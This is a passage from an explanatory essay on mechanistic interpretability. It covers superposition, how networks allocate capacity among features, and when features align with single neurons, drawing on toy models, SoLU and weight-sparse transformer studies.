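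Weight decay has this effect because it penalises large weights. A dropped feature needs no weights, while a represented one needs a vector with a length of about 1, so each additional represented feature increases the penalty. With the same data and number of dimensions, a model can have mostly dedicated features or almost none, depending on the strength of the weight decay. Importance and frequency help determine which features get priority for a dimension, but not how many features get one.

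The two regimes differ in how the loss falls as the network gets wider. In weak superposition, the loss depends on the total frequency of the dropped features, so how fast it falls depends on how frequencies are distributed. In strong superposition, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions, unless frequencies are very uneven. This is because when many vectors share *m* dimensions, the squared dot product of a typical pair is about 1/*m*. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical dot product is therefore about 0.03.

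Frequent features still have an advantage in strong superposition. Their vectors are longer and overlap less with others, while the vectors of the rarest features overlap more. But far more features have small overlaps than there are dimensions, so even these features don't get dimensions of their own.

Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in strong superposition. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding as that feature's direction. The models have tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, yet no token had a row of zeros. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as *m* to the power −0.91,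 close to the predicted −1.

This is good evidence that tokens don't have their own dimensions in the residual stream, though with so many tokens it would be surprising if most of them did. It is much weaker evidence about other features. Shi and colleagues point out that these measurements cover only the final matrix and don't identify what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network. The measurements also don't involve MLP neurons, so a minority of those neurons could still be clean.

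The absence of zero rows may also have a different cause than in the toy model. Language models are trained to give the correct next token a high probability, and all tokens compete for probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that even an unimportant token may need a non-zero row so that the model can give it a low score when it doesn't fit.

These results also don't imply that more weight decay would give a language model more dedicated features. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, where features were correlated, weight decay made related words cluster together more. Representing each feature separately requires a vector of length 1 per feature, while using the main patterns in the correlations requires much smaller weights overall. Weight decay therefore often favors merging correlated features, whereas it favors dropping some features when they are independent.

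### Limits of the toy model

In the toy model, researchers choose each feature's importance. In a language model they have to measure it, and ablating single neurons biases the measurement toward features that have their own neurons. Zeroing the French neuron removes much of the model's information about French, if the feature is concentrated there. Zeroing one of 50 neurons that jointly represent another feature removes only a small part of that feature, so the French feature would look more important even if both mattered equally. A fair test would remove each feature completely, wherever the model represents it, and then check whether the most important features are more likely to have their own neurons.

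The boundaries in the phase diagram also depend on details of the model. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in a comment published with the original paper that the diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. So the thresholds of 57% and 16% help explain the trade-off, but they aren't estimates for real networks.

The most serious limit is that the network only has to reproduce its input. An MLP layer also computes new features from old ones, which can require much more space than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for networks that must be able to perform any task from certain families of logical tasks. If depth and numerical precision are fixed, the number of outputs such a network can compute grows no faster than the square of its width, whereas the number of sparse features it can store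 can grow exponentially. A feature that could share a dimension with little error in storage might therefore need more room in a layer that computes with it.

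## How does a network divide limited capacity among features?

Listing the possible arrangements and picking the one with the lowest loss is practical for two or three features, but not for thousands. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) instead treat a layer's dimensions as a limited resource and work out how much of it each feature should get. They apply this to a small network that computes something new from its features, whereas the toy model of Elhage and colleagues only reproduces them.

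### Capacity

Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. If *w*ᵢ is the direction vector of feature *i*, its capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including *i* itself, so it grows when other directions overlap with *w*ᵢ. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by convention.

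Two opposed vectors of length 1 have a dot product of −1 with each other, and each has a dot product of 1 with itself, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The three colour features at 120 degrees each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. If one of the two opposed vectors is twice as long as the other, the longer one has a capacity of 0.8 and the shorter one 0.2.

Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity, which they called "feature dimensionality". Their formula is ‖*w*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*ŵ*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)², where *ŵ*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ rescaled to length 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by ‖*w*ᵢ‖² gives *C*ᵢ. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they found the values clustered at a few fractions, such as 1/2 for opposed pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons.

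A network can still represent a feature whose capacity is near zero. In the sparsest run of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, with 160 features in 20 dimensions, every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, so all of them would count as dropped under the study's own cutoff of 0.1. But their vectors were longer than 1, and the network reproduced its input fairly well.

### Why the total is limited

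The capacities in a layer with *m* dimensions can't add up to more than *m*. Scherlis and colleagues prove this in general, but the reason is easiest to see if the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1:

1. A feature's capacity is then the squared correlation between its true value and the reading a later layer gets from the dot product with its direction. In an opposed pair, the reading for A is A − B. Half the variance of that reading comes from A, which matches the capacity of 1/2.
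2. The layer's *m* values can be rewritten as *m* uncorrelated values with variance 1. Each is a weighted sum of the features, and its squared weights add up to 1. Each squared weight is also the squared correlation with that feature, so each value has a total of 1 to divide among all the features.
3. The *m* values therefore have a total of *m* to divide. A dot product is only one way of combining them, so it can't extract more than this.

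A layer can also waste capacity. Two features at 60 degrees in a plane have capacities of 0.8 each, or 1.6 in total, although there is room for 2. A later layer could separate them perfectly by reading each one along a direction perpendicular to the other. Scherlis and colleagues give an alternative definition of capacity under which both features would therefore score 1. So whether a feature counts as having a whole dimension depends partly on how we assume later layers read it.

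### The allocation rule

The marginal benefit of capacity is how fast the loss falls as a feature gets more of it. Suppose that extra capacity never raises the loss, and that the network can achieve any division of the budget. At the best division, no transfer of capacity from one feature to another can lower the loss. It follows that:

- All features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit. If one had more to gain than another, moving capacity to it would lower the loss.
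- A dedicated feature has at least that marginal benefit even at *C* = 1. It would gain from more capacity, but a feature can't use more than one dimension.
- An ignored feature has at most that marginal benefit even at *C* = 0, so its first bit of capacity is worth more elsewhere.

Suppose that two features share one dimension and each adds *v*[(1 − *C*) + (1 − *C*)²]/2 to the loss, where *v* is the feature's importance and *C* is its capacity. This loss is *v* when the feature is ignored and zero when it has a dedicated dimension. The marginal benefit of capacity is *v*(3 − 2*C*)/2, which falls from 1.5*v* at *C* = 0 to 0.5*v* at *C* = 1.

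If the first feature is twice as important as the second, their marginal benefits are equal when the first has 5/6 (about 0.83) of the dimension. The first feature gets the whole dimension only if its marginal benefit at *C* = 1 is at least the second feature's at *C* = 0. This requires 0.5*v*₁ ≥ 1.5*v*₂, so the first feature must be at least three times as important as the second.

| *v*₁/*v*₂ | Capacity of first feature | Capacity of second feature | Marginal benefit, first (with *v*₂ = 1) | Marginal benefit, second |
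|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The difference in loss between splits can be small. At a ratio of 2, the total loss is 0.96 with the best split, 1.00 when the first feature gets all the capacity, and 1.13 with an equal split.

### Increasing and diminishing returns

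The example has diminishing returns because each addition of capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose instead that the loss is *v*[3(1 − *C*) − (1 − *C*)²]/2. The loss still falls from *v* to zero as *C* rises from 0 to 1, but the marginal benefit rises from 0.5*v* to 1.5*v*. Splitting one dimension equally between two equally important features then gives a total loss of 1.25*v*, compared with *v* if either feature gets the whole dimension.

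With increasing returns, an equal split of capacity between two equally important features is the worst division, even though their marginal benefits are equal there. Moving a little capacity to one feature raises what it gains from the next addition and lowers what the other loses from the next reduction, so the total benefit keeps rising until one feature has all the capacity. A tiny difference in importance can determine which feature gets it.

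Sparsity largely determines whether a feature has diminishing or increasing returns to capacity. Shi and colleagues work out a case with two features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability *p*. The features are stored in opposite directions, so each gets half a dimension, and are read with a ReLU. This captures a fraction 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance. At *p* = 1%, the first half of a dimension captures 99% of the variance and the second half adds only 1%. At *p* = 40%, the first half captures 33% and the second half adds 67%.

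Here too, capacity understates how well a network can read a feature. The capacity is 1/2 at any *p*, because the definition assumes the network reads the feature without a ReLU.

### A network that computes squares

Scherlis and colleagues derive exactly how one small network divides its capacity among features. The network's target is a weighted sum of squares, *v*₁*x*₁² + *v*₂*x*₂² + …, where each *x* is a feature with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the neurons' outputs and a bias. The network has fewer neurons than features.

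Suppose a network has only one neuron and its target is *x*₁² + *x*₂². The neuron could compute (*x*₁ + *x*₂)², which contains both squares but also an unwanted product, 2*x*₁*x*₂. This product is zero unless both features are active. The neuron could instead compute *x*₁² and ignore the second feature.

The better option depends on the features' kurtosis, *k*, which here is the average of *x*⁴. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally very large. Ignoring a feature gives a loss of *k* − 1, while sharing with the best weights gives 4(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). Sharing is therefore better exactly when *k* is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

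Rarer features have higher kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability *p* and its active values are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/*p*, which exceeds 3 when *p* is below 60%. When kurtosis is 3 or less, returns never diminish, and the features with the largest *v* each get a dimension while the rest get nothing. When it is above 3, some features can share dimensions.

The table applies their formulas to one feature whose *v* differs from that of all the others. It shows how many times larger than the others' this *v* must be for the feature to get its own dimension, and the ratio at or below which the network ignores the feature.

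| Each feature is active on | Kurtosis | Dedicated from (2 features, 1 dimension) | Dedicated from (1,000 features, 100 dimensions) | Ignored up to (1,000 features, 100 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of inputs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 26% | 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 18 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 180 | 90 | 9.2 | 0.10 |

At a kurtosis of 7, two features in one dimension divide it exactly as in the earlier example. But *v* is a coefficient here, and the loss from ignoring a feature is proportional to *v*², so a ratio of 90 means that ignoring the feature would add about 8,000 times as much loss.

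The threshold in *v* for a feature to get its own dimension keeps rising as features become rarer if the network has one dimension, but levels off at 999/99, or about 10, with 100 dimensions and 1,000 features. It levels off because the network divides capacity in proportion to *v* when kurtosis is very high. If the other 999 features get about a tenth of a dimension each, a feature with ten times their *v* gets a whole dimension. This is the most encouraging result for importance as an explanation of clean neurons, because a moderately large advantage is enough however rare the features are.

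This doesn't carry over to every network. Scherlis and colleagues trained their own network and one from Elhage and colleagues with three activation functions each. Their own network gave similar results with all three, including ReLU and GELU. But when the network from Elhage and colleagues had six features and three dimensions, a feature could remain shared even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This didn't happen with five dimensions.

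### Blocks

Scherlis and colleagues also prove that when a layer uses its full capacity, its features fall into blocks, with features in different blocks perpendicular to each other. A dedicated feature has a block to itself. Each block has a whole number of dimensions, and the capacities of its features add up to that number. Within a block, a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its vector.

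Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged in three dimensions as a triangle and an opposed pair. The three features in the triangle each had a capacity of 2/3 and the two in the pair each had 1/2, instead of all five having 3/5.

Of the two toy models, the network of Elhage and colleagues tends to form many small blocks, while the squaring network puts all its shared features into one large block. In a large block, capacity can be divided in any proportion, so it changes smoothly with importance. In the network with small blocks, capacity often stays near 1/2 over a wide range of importance. This is probably because the network has to reproduce each feature at the right strength, which keeps the vectors close to length 1, and two opposed vectors of equal length always have half a dimension each.

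Small blocks may also explain why a very important feature can still share a dimension. Six features fit into three dimensions as three opposed pairs. If one feature takes a whole dimension, the other five have to fit into two, where they interfere with each other more. If there were five dimensions, the other five features would have four dimensions left, and only two of them would need to share.

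Block size also affects how interpretable the neurons can be. Small blocks allow a rotation of the directions in which each neuron responds to only a few features, whereas with one large block, most neurons respond to many features under any rotation.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use all their available capacity. They trained the model of Elhage and colleagues 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions and a range of sparsities. The total capacity was close to the number of dimensions in every run, but fell slightly short when features were very sparse. The shortfall can be larger, since the 160 features with a capacity of 0.08 add up to only about 13 of their 20 dimensions, though that network may not have reached the best arrangement. Ivanov and colleagues verified full use only in toy models.

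### Applying the rule to a real model

Without *v* and the loss curve for each feature in a language model, we can't use the rule to identify which features should get dedicated capacity, and almost any observed allocation would be consistent with some set of loss curves.

If the set of features is fixed and returns diminish, a wider layer lowers the marginal benefit at which features share, so some ignored features should become shared and some shared features should become dedicated. This prediction is hard to check because a larger model may also learn features that a smaller one doesn't.

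The rule also means that a feature's importance depends on the benefit of its last bit of capacity, which can be tiny even if the loss would rise sharply without the feature. Suppose feature P adds 10(1 − *C*)⁴ to the loss and feature Q adds 2(1 − *C*). Ignoring P adds five times as much loss as ignoring Q, but a rough reading of P removes most of that loss. If they share one dimension, P gets 0.63 of it. Even if ignoring P added 1,000 times as much loss as ignoring Q, P would get only 0.94, because its marginal benefit at *C* = 1 is zero.

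The 8% rise in loss from ablating the French neuron is therefore evidence about the feature's total benefit, not about whether it needed a whole neuron. A more relevant experiment would add a little interference from unrelated features to the model's readout of the French feature and measure how quickly the loss rises.

The rule also assumes that only the amount of capacity matters. This is true in the squaring network, because the features are independent and the benefit of capacity for one feature doesn't depend on which others it overlaps with. In text, the benefit often does depend on which features overlap. Python code and romance novels can share a dimension with almost no increase in loss, while moving "December" and "Christmas" apart to give each more capacity could raise the loss.

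Capacity is difficult to measure because the formula needs the direction of every feature. A missing feature makes the others look more dedicated than they are. If a researcher finds only two of the three colour features, each appears to have a capacity of 0.8 instead of 2/3.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tries to measure something similar in trained networks. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned features, and calculates an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over them. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing the effective number by the number of neurons gives an average number of features per neuron. This average doesn't show whether a minority of features have a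 dimension each, and it depends on which features the autoencoder learns.

A feature with a capacity of 1 doesn't necessarily have its own neuron, because rotating all the directions together leaves every capacity unchanged. In the squaring network, the rotation doesn't affect the output either. One neuron that computes *x*₁² and another that computes *x*₂² give the same total as two polysemantic neurons that compute (*x*₁ + *x*₂)²/2 and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/2.

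## When does a feature line up with a single neuron?

Feature directions line up with neurons only by accident unless something in the network or its training treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

### Why a dedicated dimension can point anywhere

In the toy model behind the phase diagram, the hidden layer has no activation function, so the output is ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Multiplying *W* by a rotation matrix *O* rotates all the feature directions together. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two rotations cancel in the output, since (*OW*)ᵀ(*OW*) = *W*ᵀ*W*. The rotated network gives the same output for every input, so it has the same loss.

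So even if features A and B each have their own dimension, both neurons may respond to both features, as in the 45-degree example from Shi and colleagues. Weight decay doesn't favor one neuron per feature over this mixing, since rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. A network that starts from random weights will almost certainly end up with its dedicated dimensions between the neuron axes.

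### What an activation function changes

Now suppose we apply a ReLU to each hidden neuron. If A and B lie on the neuron axes and are never negative, the ReLU has no effect on them. After a 45-degree rotation, one neuron computes 0.71(A − B) and the other 0.71(A + B). Whenever B is larger than A, the ReLU sets the first neuron to zero, leaving only the sum. The inputs A = 0.2, B = 0.8 and A = 0.4, B = 0.6 then both produce the activations (0, 0.71), so later layers cannot distinguish them.

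This is how an elementwise activation function creates a privileged basis. The squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues is an exception, because rotation doesn't change its output.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the effect by training small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reproduce it, with activation functions that act along directions other than the neuron axes. One network had 24 hidden neurons and applied tanh, an S-shaped function, along 48 chosen directions. After training on handwritten digits, its hidden vectors clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neuron axes. The clustering was absent before training. The tanh didn't produce it by acting directly on the hidden vectors, because Bird measured them before any activation function had acted.

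So the activation function determined which directions the representations favored. This doesn't show that each direction represents one feature, though Bird did find some directions that matched a recognisable category of images. The test also lacked the most obvious control. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) points out that Bird didn't compare these networks with ones whose activation functions treat all directions alike. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) develops such functions, which would leave no reason to single out individual neurons.

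Activation functions may not be the only cause of special axes. Bird lists the starting weights, normalisation and the training algorithm as other possible sources, and he chose versions of these that he expected to be neutral. Ordinary language models are trained without that precaution, which may be why some coordinates of the residual stream look special even though no activation function acts on them.

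### A toy model with real neurons

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, so that *h* = ReLU(*Wx*) and *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before it. At each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

When features were frequent, the neurons were monosemantic, each representing one feature. As the features became sparser, some neurons took on several features while others in the same network still had one. At higher sparsity the neurons became polysemantic, with a few features each at first and then more. Even the shared features were still arranged by neuron, since each feature typically used a particular set of neurons.

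This reproduces the mixture of clean and shared neurons in real models, but the network has no use for its hidden ReLU, which only restricts how it can store information. When the researchers gave the hidden neurons biases, training made all the biases positive. This kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and the hidden layer behaved as if it had no activation function. Without biases, a network with enough features could get a similar effect by averaging over many of them. (A task that requires nonlinear computation avoids this problem.)

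In the 45-degree mixture of A and B, adding 0.71 to the neuron that computes 0.71(A − B) keeps its value from going below zero. The ReLU then leaves it unchanged, and a later layer can recover both features exactly. A ReLU therefore favors the neuron axes only if such offsets are unavailable or penalized.

### The cost of an offset

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, propose that pressure to keep activity low can make features line up with single neurons. Their theory comes from neuroscience, where firing uses energy and a firing rate can't be negative. They measure a layer's activity by summing the average squared activation of each neuron. They also limit the size of the weights that read from the layer, because otherwise a network could shrink all its activations and compensate with larger weights.

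Suppose a layer has to represent two independent factors, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1.

- With separate neurons, the activations are *s*₁ and *s*₂. The average square of each is 1/3, so the cost is 2/3.
- With a 45-degree mixture, the activations are (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2. Their average squares are 7/12 and 1/12, which also add up to 2/3. But the difference can be as low as −0.71, so that neuron needs an offset of 0.71, which raises its average square to 7/12. The cost is now 7/6.

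The offset accounts for the whole increase. For a mixture at an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the cost is 2/3 + ½ sin 2θ. A tilt of 10 degrees raises it from 0.67 to 0.84. For small angles, the increase is roughly proportional to the angle, so even a slight tilt raises the cost noticeably.

Whittington and colleagues prove that, for independent factors with the same variance and range, each neuron in the most efficient linear code responds to at most one factor. Several neurons can still respond to the same factor, because four copies of a neuron at half strength, each read with half the weight, are exactly as efficient as the original.

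They also trained networks with one linear hidden layer on mixtures of six independent factors. The neurons separated the factors only if training included all three constraints (non-negative activations, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights).

### A correction to the theorem

The published version of the main theorem didn't require a linear code, and a later correction by Whittington and colleagues shows that it is false without that condition. Our example shows why. A network can replace the difference neuron and its offset with two neurons, ReLU((*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2) and ReLU((*s*₂ − *s*₁)/√2). One is active when *s*₁ is larger and the other when *s*₂ is larger. Neither needs an offset, so the activity cost of the mixture falls back to 2/3, the same as with separate neurons. The mixture's remaining disadvantages are a third neuron and more output weights.

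The correction gives a counterexample in which two factors range from −1 to 1 and the layer has four neurons. A mixed code of this split type has an activity cost of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code. An unmixed code that gives each factor one neuron for its positive values and one for its negative values also has an activity cost of 2/3, so activity cost doesn't favor unmixed neurons here.

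Real MLP neurons are nonlinear, so the evidence for them comes from simulations rather than the theorem. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers under the same constraints. Every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures of them. When they cubed the inputs first, only the later layers separated the factors.

### Which combinations of values occur

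Whittington and colleagues' theorem assumes independent factors, which are rare in real data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that a weaker condition is enough. A mixed neuron needs a large offset only if its factors reach their extreme values together, so whether factors get their own neurons depends on which combinations of extreme values ever occur.

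The table compares three datasets in which each factor can be −1, 0 or 1. The costs include the smallest offsets that keep every activation at or above zero.

| Combinations in the data | Cost of separate neurons | Cost of 45-degree mixture |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), equally common | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, but matching signs are four times as common | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally common | 3 | 2 |

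In the middle row, the factors have a correlation of 0.6, but separate neurons are still more efficient because every combination of extremes occurs. In the bottom row, the correlation is zero, but mixing is more efficient because the two factors are never extreme at once. Each mixed neuron therefore needs an offset of only 0.71, compared with 1 for each separate neuron.

Dorrell and colleagues give an exact condition for when linear codes should separate factors. Data that contain all the extreme combinations of the factors satisfy this condition. In one experiment, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

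The pattern also held in nonlinear networks. One ReLU network was trained on images with a single lit pixel to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, different hidden neurons represented the two variables when the variables were independent. Removing extreme combinations of the variables from the data made the neurons increasingly mix the two. Removing other combinations, or adding correlations while keeping all the extremes, had much less effect.

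Sparse text features are usually zero and never negative, so a neuron that adds two of them needs no offset. The neuron's average squared activity is the sum of the two features' average squares plus twice the average of their product. That product is zero if the features never occur together. Penalizing activity therefore doesn't favor separate neurons for Python code and romance novels, and only weakly favors them for two rare, independent features.

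The theory also leaves out competition for neurons, because it requires more neurons than factors and perfect reconstruction, so superposition can't arise. Requiring perfect reconstruction makes a combination that occurs once in a million inputs matter as much for the offset as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best codes ignored very rare combinations.

In one of their simulations, a network tracked the positions of three objects, and each neuron encoded one object. The positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would wrongly conclude that the neurons for the third were mixed, because that object's position was correlated with the other two. Some apparently polysemantic neurons in language models could likewise be dedicated to a feature nobody has thought to test.

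### Clean neurons in ordinary MLPs

Weight decay is common in machine learning, but explicit penalties on neuron activity are not. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can specialise in ordinary MLPs trained to reduce squared error. The inputs came from 25 clusters, and a different input coordinate determined the correct output in each cluster. The networks had 4,096 hidden neurons and received no cluster labels.

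The researchers counted a neuron as specialised if its input weights lay almost entirely along the two directions relevant to one cluster. They then checked whether more than half of the neuron's squared activation came from that cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all clusters would get 4% from each.

| Activation function | Neurons in use | Share of these that specialised | Share of specialised neurons mostly active on their own cluster |
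|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

Like the neurons in Llama, ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons multiply two quantities. With randomised weight directions, essentially no neurons counted as specialised, so training produced the alignment between features and neurons.

The activation function clearly affects how many neurons are clean, but not in a simple way. GELU networks had the largest share of specialised neurons, yet fewer than half of those were active mainly on one cluster. The conditions also favored clean neurons, since there were many more neurons than clusters and the task required nonlinear neurons. The standard for "mainly" was lenient too, because only more than half of a neuron's squared activation had to come from one cluster, so 40% could come from others.

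### Softmax linear units

If the activation function affects alignment, researchers might be able to design one that produces cleaner neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic by replacing the activation function in transformer MLP layers with SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*). Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Each neuron's value is multiplied by its share, so neurons compete:

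- (4, 0, 0, 0) stays close to (4, 0, 0, 0).
- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

A feature concentrated on one neuron keeps its strength, while one spread over many neurons becomes much weaker.

The researchers compared SoLU models with standard ones at five sizes, using 60 random neurons from each model. Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from spent one or two minutes reading its top examples. They marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, SoLU raised it only from 33% to 42%.

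SoLU alone made the models perform like standard models 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a set of activations and rescales them to a standard size, removed this penalty, but it can also undo what SoLU does. For example, SoLU turns the spread-out pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm turns this back into (1, −1, 1, −1).

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models were using LayerNorm to recover features that SoLU had suppressed. To check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. But the result fits the loss of performance without LayerNorm, and both suggest that the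 models benefited from features that didn't line up with neurons.

The rise to 60% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the evaluators saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. SoLU is designed to make strong activations cleaner, and the researchers later wrote that clean top examples probably didn't reliably show whether a neuron was monosemantic overall. Bricken and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, later extracted features with a sparse autoencoder instead of looking for them in neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar shift across the field, from single neurons to directions in activation space.

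### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the weights instead of the activation function. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

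Limiting the number of non-zero weights favors lining features up with single neurons, but weight decay doesn't. If two features each connect to their own neuron, the connections need two non-zero weights. Rotating the features by 45 degrees, so that each connects to both neurons, raises this to four but doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, which is what weight decay penalizes. Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore uses up more of the limited number of weights.

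The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the loss below a target. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings had 12 components and 9 connections. One of its MLP neurons detected quotation marks, and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. When the researchers checked the circuit's components on all kinds of training text, only some were exactly monosemantic.

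*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

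Some polysemanticity also remained, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where concepts were often spread over several components that also served other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The models may have been too narrow, with thousands of neurons per layer, while sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Or a little superposition within small groups of neurons may be useful no matter how wide the model is.

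## Does a feature that needs a nonlinear gate need its own neuron?

A feature may need its own neuron if computing it requires an activation function, because activation functions act on neurons one at a time. This applies to a feature that has to exceed a threshold or that depends on two others being present together. A feature that the network only stores or passes on can lie along any direction.

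### The gate argument

The simplest example is a logical AND. Suppose *a* is 1 if the previous word is "prime" and 0 otherwise, and *b* is 1 if the current word is "factors" and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can detect the phrase "prime factors". For the sum to be zero whenever only one of the words is present, both weights must be zero, but then the sum is also zero when both words are present. A single neuron can detect the phrase by computing ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

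We can add a second phrase, "International Coven", with inputs *c* and *d*. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to both phrases. The table compares a neuron that detects only the first phrase with one that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* − 1).

| Text | Neuron for "prime factors" only | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "prime" and an unrelated word | 0 | 0 |
| "prime factors" | 1 | 1 |
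| "International Coven" | 0 | 1 |
| "prime Coven" | 0 | 1 |

The shared neuron fires on the mixture "prime Coven". It adds the four inputs together before applying the threshold, so no later layer can tell from this neuron's output alone which phrase it has detected.

This is a good argument only against putting two gates on one neuron. Every genuinely new feature that an MLP layer computes needs a nonlinearity, so if each one also needed its own neuron, most neurons would be clean, but they aren't. The argument also doesn't account for groups of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found two-word phrases that a small set of neurons represents jointly, although no single neuron in the set does.

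### The absolute-value task

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a task that requires an activation function. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, and the network has to output each feature's absolute value. This takes two ReLU neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution.

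The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before it. Without sharing, the neurons could handle only 20 features.

| Each feature is active on | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 30–100% of inputs | All monosemantic |
| 10% | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | A small number highly polysemantic, for unimportant features |
| 1% | More highly polysemantic neurons, but many still monosemantic |
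| 0.1% | All highly polysemantic |

The clean neurons mostly belonged to the most important features. All 100 features needed the same gate, so the gate can't explain why only some got their own neurons. Whether a feature got its own neuron depended on importance and sparsity, just as storage did.

A gate may still make sharing less favorable. In the storage network with a hidden ReLU, all the neurons were clean only when features were active on at least half of inputs, and none were clean once that share fell to about 8%. In the absolute-value task, the network still had clean neurons at much greater sparsity. This is only weak evidence, because the two networks also differed in size and range of importance.

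Many shared neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Elhage and colleagues traced how some of these neurons limited interference between the features. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B.

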